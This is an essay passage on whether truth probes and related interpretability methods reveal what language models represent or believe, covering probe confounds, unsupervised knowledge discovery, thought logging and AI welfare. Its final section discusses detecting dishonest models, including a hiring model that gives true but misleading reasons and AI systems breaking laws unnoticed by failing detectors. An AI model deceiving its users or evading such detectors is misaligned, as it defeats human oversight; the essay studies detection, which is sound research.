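Not everyone accepts this last condition, that a representation must be capable of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions on information and use but omits this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Chalmers thinks the possibility of error is a test of a good theory of content rather than part of what gives a state its content. The condition is still useful for truth probes. When a probe marks a false sentence as true, either the model has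 the fact wrong or the probe has misread the model, and an accuracy score counts both as probe errors. Correcting the activation and observing the model's behaviour can help distinguish the two.

Harding deliberately leaves the grounding problem open. She stipulates the model's task instead of asking whether the task involves the world. She argues that researchers would need her conditions even if somebody solved the grounding problem, because they could know that models can represent the world without knowing which features of it they represent. Her conditions also apply only to parts of a model. If a state met all three, some component would represent truth, much as neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, but we still wouldn't know whether the model as a whole believed anything.

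### Separating truth from its rivals

Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could have detected to reach impressive accuracy on the sentences they used. A sentence might be true and easy to verify online, commonly believed, or accepted by scientists. Better test sentences can rule out some of these alternatives to truth but not all, because researchers can use only sentences they can label with confidence, and those tend to be sentences most people accept and anyone can look up. One of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences says that humans have five senses. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this isn't clearly true, so a probe for common belief might match the label better than a probe for truth.

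Harding's tests can't separate two properties that coincide on every test sentence, because the activations carry exactly the same information about both, and no intervention can erase the information about one and leave the rest intact. Harding recommends running the test on inputs where the properties differ. If researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other, she allows that there may be no fact about which property the activations represent.

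Two examples show how to separate them. Suppose a survey finds that most people in the West think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Suppose also that a model's training text included an unpublished parish register recording that a village's first baker was called Marchand.

| Sentence | True | Believed by most people in the West | True and easy to verify online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
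| Lyon is the capital of France | No | No | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Yes | No |
| The village's first baker was called Marchand | Yes | No | No |

The sentences about France can't distinguish the three properties. A truth probe should reject the sentence about Sydney and accept the one about the baker. A probe for popular belief should do the opposite, and a probe for easily verified truth should reject both. A probe that guessed at random would give the same two answers as a truth probe one time in four, so the researcher would need many sentences of each kind.

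If the probe classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, it may be detecting popular belief, or the model may have the capital wrong. The model's other answers help to decide between these explanations. If it sends travellers to Canberra to see the embassies because Canberra is the capital, it has the fact right, and the probe is detecting something other than what the model treats as true.

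If the probe classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, the researcher still has to check that the model uses what the probe detects. Moving the activation towards the probe's "true" side should make the model direct travellers to Sydney when they want to visit the capital. It should not change the model's answer when someone asks what most people think the capital is.

Researchers have had some success in separating truth from other properties that a probe might detect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish statements that people of an earlier era believed from statements that were false by that era's standards. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so those models seem to represent whether a statement was believed separately from whether it is true. But the paper warns that its truth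 probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes training examples in which the truth was indistinguishable from the answer the model was supposed to give. With a larger training set that included labelled examples of that rival answer, a probe recovered the truth perfectly from the model's final layer. The paper leaves questions of causation to future work.

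The problem is worst for the stipulated model because it judges only one sentence. Its verdict therefore coincides with every property of that sentence, including being true, being in English and containing the word "Paris".

### Whose knowledge does a probe find?

Burns and colleagues tried to find a representation of truth without labels by looking for scores that were consistent between a sentence and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this consistency isn't unique to truth.

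We can divide some questions into two groups and let g be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Suppose a probe gives the score g to each question followed by "yes" and 1 − g to the same question followed by "no". The two scores always add up to 1, so the penalty for inconsistency is zero. One of them is always 0, so the penalty for scores close to 0.5 is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss however we divide the questions.

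The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of texts containing film reviews. The probes were meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance, and a substantial number sorted the texts perfectly by the random word. In another experiment, the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers point out that these probes might instead have detected only whether two words in the text, each either "positive" or "negative", were the same.

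A commenter on a blog post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues objected that a banana detector should have a high loss, since it would give both versions of a question the same score. But the probe detects a combination of words, giving a high score to "banana" with "positive" and to "shed" with "negative", as in the proof. Models apparently encode such combinations in a form that a linear probe can read.

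Burns replied differently, arguing that only a few features of a model would behave like knowledge, so researchers could check them all. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs could be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues also see no objective way to tell which feature represents the model's own knowledge. Their argument is partly conjecture. When they looked for probes that had picked up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, the ones they found were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate, though most of the team remained 90% to 95% confident in the idea.

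In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. They asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method they tested on Llama 3.1 8B matched the political labels better than the factual ones. One of these methods was a probe that had learned to separate true from false on labelled comparisons of numbers.

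Labels help if they are for the right kind of sentence. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the model still encoded the information about the reviews. But those labels record what the researcher knows, and the researcher may have no labels for what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues say they would become more optimistic about methods without labels if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters they simulate.

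### Reading whole thoughts

Suppose a researcher finds that a model's features for "Paris", "capital" and "France" are all active. These features could be active whether the model is representing that Paris is the capital of France or that it isn't. Even if the researcher can identify the claim, the model might accept it, be trying to make it true or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for states such as believing a claim, wanting it to be true or supposing it. Chalmers calls the attempt to identify these attitudes in a system "propositional interpretability".

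Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess player, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes a claim arguably also believes endlessly many others of the form "this claim or that one".

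Existing methods provide only fragments of such a log. Chalmers describes work from 2024 in which Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find people's names, another to find countries and a third to match each name to a country. Together, the probes could recover the whole claim that Greg lives in Italy.

Chalmers also distinguishes a lasting belief from a judgement made at the moment. For example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He suggests that a neural network's lasting beliefs would be in its parameters and its current judgements in its activations. So a truth probe detects at most a current judgement. To find a lasting belief, a researcher would also have to know what the parameters lead the model to do on other occasions.

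Propositional interpretability assumes that a theory could specify what a system's states are about, given the facts about its computation and surroundings. No complete theory exists. According to Chalmers, most candidates appeal to what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better but often leave their content indeterminate. "Capital" is also an abstract concept, so the content of a log entry about capitals would probably depend heavily on use and might also be indeterminate.

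If externalists are right, nobody could fill in such a log from activations alone, because two identical models in different surroundings could have states about different things. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or settling for "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. A log of narrow content could replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here". An entry about "the city that people call Paris" might predict a model's answers just as well as one about Paris, so a log could be useful without settling the question of referential grounding.

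Chalmers's programme doesn't assume that models have minds, because it allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

### When no human sentence fits

A thought log has to be written in some language, but Chalmers accepts that some of a system's attitudes may have contents that none of our sentences express. Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model's states may have "alien" contents is a reason to expect such attitudes.

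Suppose a model's "capital" state tracked the city whose name news reports use to refer to a country's government. Then "the model believes that Paris is the capital of France" would be only an approximate translation of that state. It would help us predict what the model writes about France, but it could mislead us about the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam but news reports use "The Hague" to refer to the government.

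The word "true" may also be only an approximate translation of what a model represents. One rival to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann discuss is the property of being true or asserted in textbooks. A model might sort sentences by something like this property because doing so helps it predict text. That property would then be the best available description of what the model represents, and a researcher choosing between "true" and "commonly believed" would have only two bad translations to choose from.

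It would be hard to tell an alien concept from a familiar one that the model applies badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a good theory of content for neural networks should explain how error is possible and help predict the effects of interventions. If a model has the news reporters' concept, it should name The Hague consistently, and strengthening the internal state should also push its answers towards seats of government in other countries. If it has our concept and made a mistake about the Netherlands, we have no reason to expect this pattern.

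### From decoding to understanding

A researcher who has studied a model's activations for "Paris is the capital of France" might make any of the following claims, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Each needs evidence beyond what supports the previous one.

1. Truth can be decoded from the activations. A probe must classify new sentences correctly, including negated sentences and sentences on new subjects.
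2. The probe decodes truth and not a rival. The test must include many sentences on which truth differs from popular belief, ease of verification and the opinions of people mentioned in the text.
3. The model uses a truth-like signal. Changing the signal must change what the model does in the way that a different view of the facts would, while its reports of other people's opinions stay the same.
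4. The signal represents truth and can be wrong. The researcher must find mistakes that the model makes because of the signal, and show that correcting the signal corrects them.
5. The state is about Paris. This takes evidence from outside the activations, such as a training history that selected the state for carrying information about the city.
6. The model believes that Paris is the capital of France. The state must play the part of a belief across many tasks, and not that of a supposition or a record of what some character thinks. The researcher also has to say whether the believer is the language model alone or a larger system with memory and tools.
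7. The model believes it with understanding. The model must be able to apply "capital" to unfamiliar cases and draw the inferences that the concept supports.

The order isn't strict. Mandelkern and Linzen don't use probes to argue that a model's words refer, and an interpretationist could infer a belief from behaviour without finding any internal signal. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth. They look for one in models because they think a model's behaviour offers too little evidence, while its internal states are easy to inspect.

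Researchers sometimes claim more than their evidence shows. Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", but their experiment showed only that a probe could separate true sentences from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more careful. It reports consistent truth directions in capable models but not in weaker ones, and notes that its probes may not measure truth and that the directions' causal role is unclear.

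### Lie detectors and the welfare of machines

Farquhar and colleagues call a model dishonest when its output contradicts knowledge encoded in it. They set aside the debate over whether models believe anything, because they want to access whatever makes a model's predictions successful. By this standard, a detector could flag a model that wrote "Lyon is the capital of France" while its truth signal favoured Paris, even if the model didn't understand what a capital is. But in everyday use a lie also involves an intention to mislead, which a truth signal can't reveal.

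The detector needs to read the right signal. If it read the knowledge of a character the model was simulating, it would compare the model's statements with the wrong beliefs. If it read popular belief, it would work well on questions people can check, but it would fail to flag a model that repeated a common mistake while its own information pointed to the truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go undetected. They give the example of a method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, which nobody could test because nobody would have the correct answers.

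Detecting some kinds of deception requires more than a truth signal. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons. Everything it says about the candidates could be true even if race or gender had influenced its recommendation. To detect that influence, an employer would have to know which internal states led to the recommendation.

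Arguments about AI welfare depend more heavily on beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents built on language models have both, and may therefore have wellbeing. Generalized attitudes are too weak to support this conclusion, since a thermostat has them and few people think a cold room is bad for it. Chalmers associates moral status with much more than these attitudes. He thinks a conscious, fully reflective rational agent would arguably have rights like a person's, in which case logging its thoughts might violate its privacy.

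An argument from desires to welfare doesn't obviously require much concept mastery, because a hungry infant can want milk without knowing what milk is. It is also not clear that the desires must be about the world outside the text. But referential grounding would affect what counts as good for an agent. Suppose an agent does well when it gets what it wants, and it wants a parcel to reach Paris. If the desire is about the city, only the parcel's arrival would satisfy it, but if the desire is only about text, a false delivery notice would satisfy it just as well.
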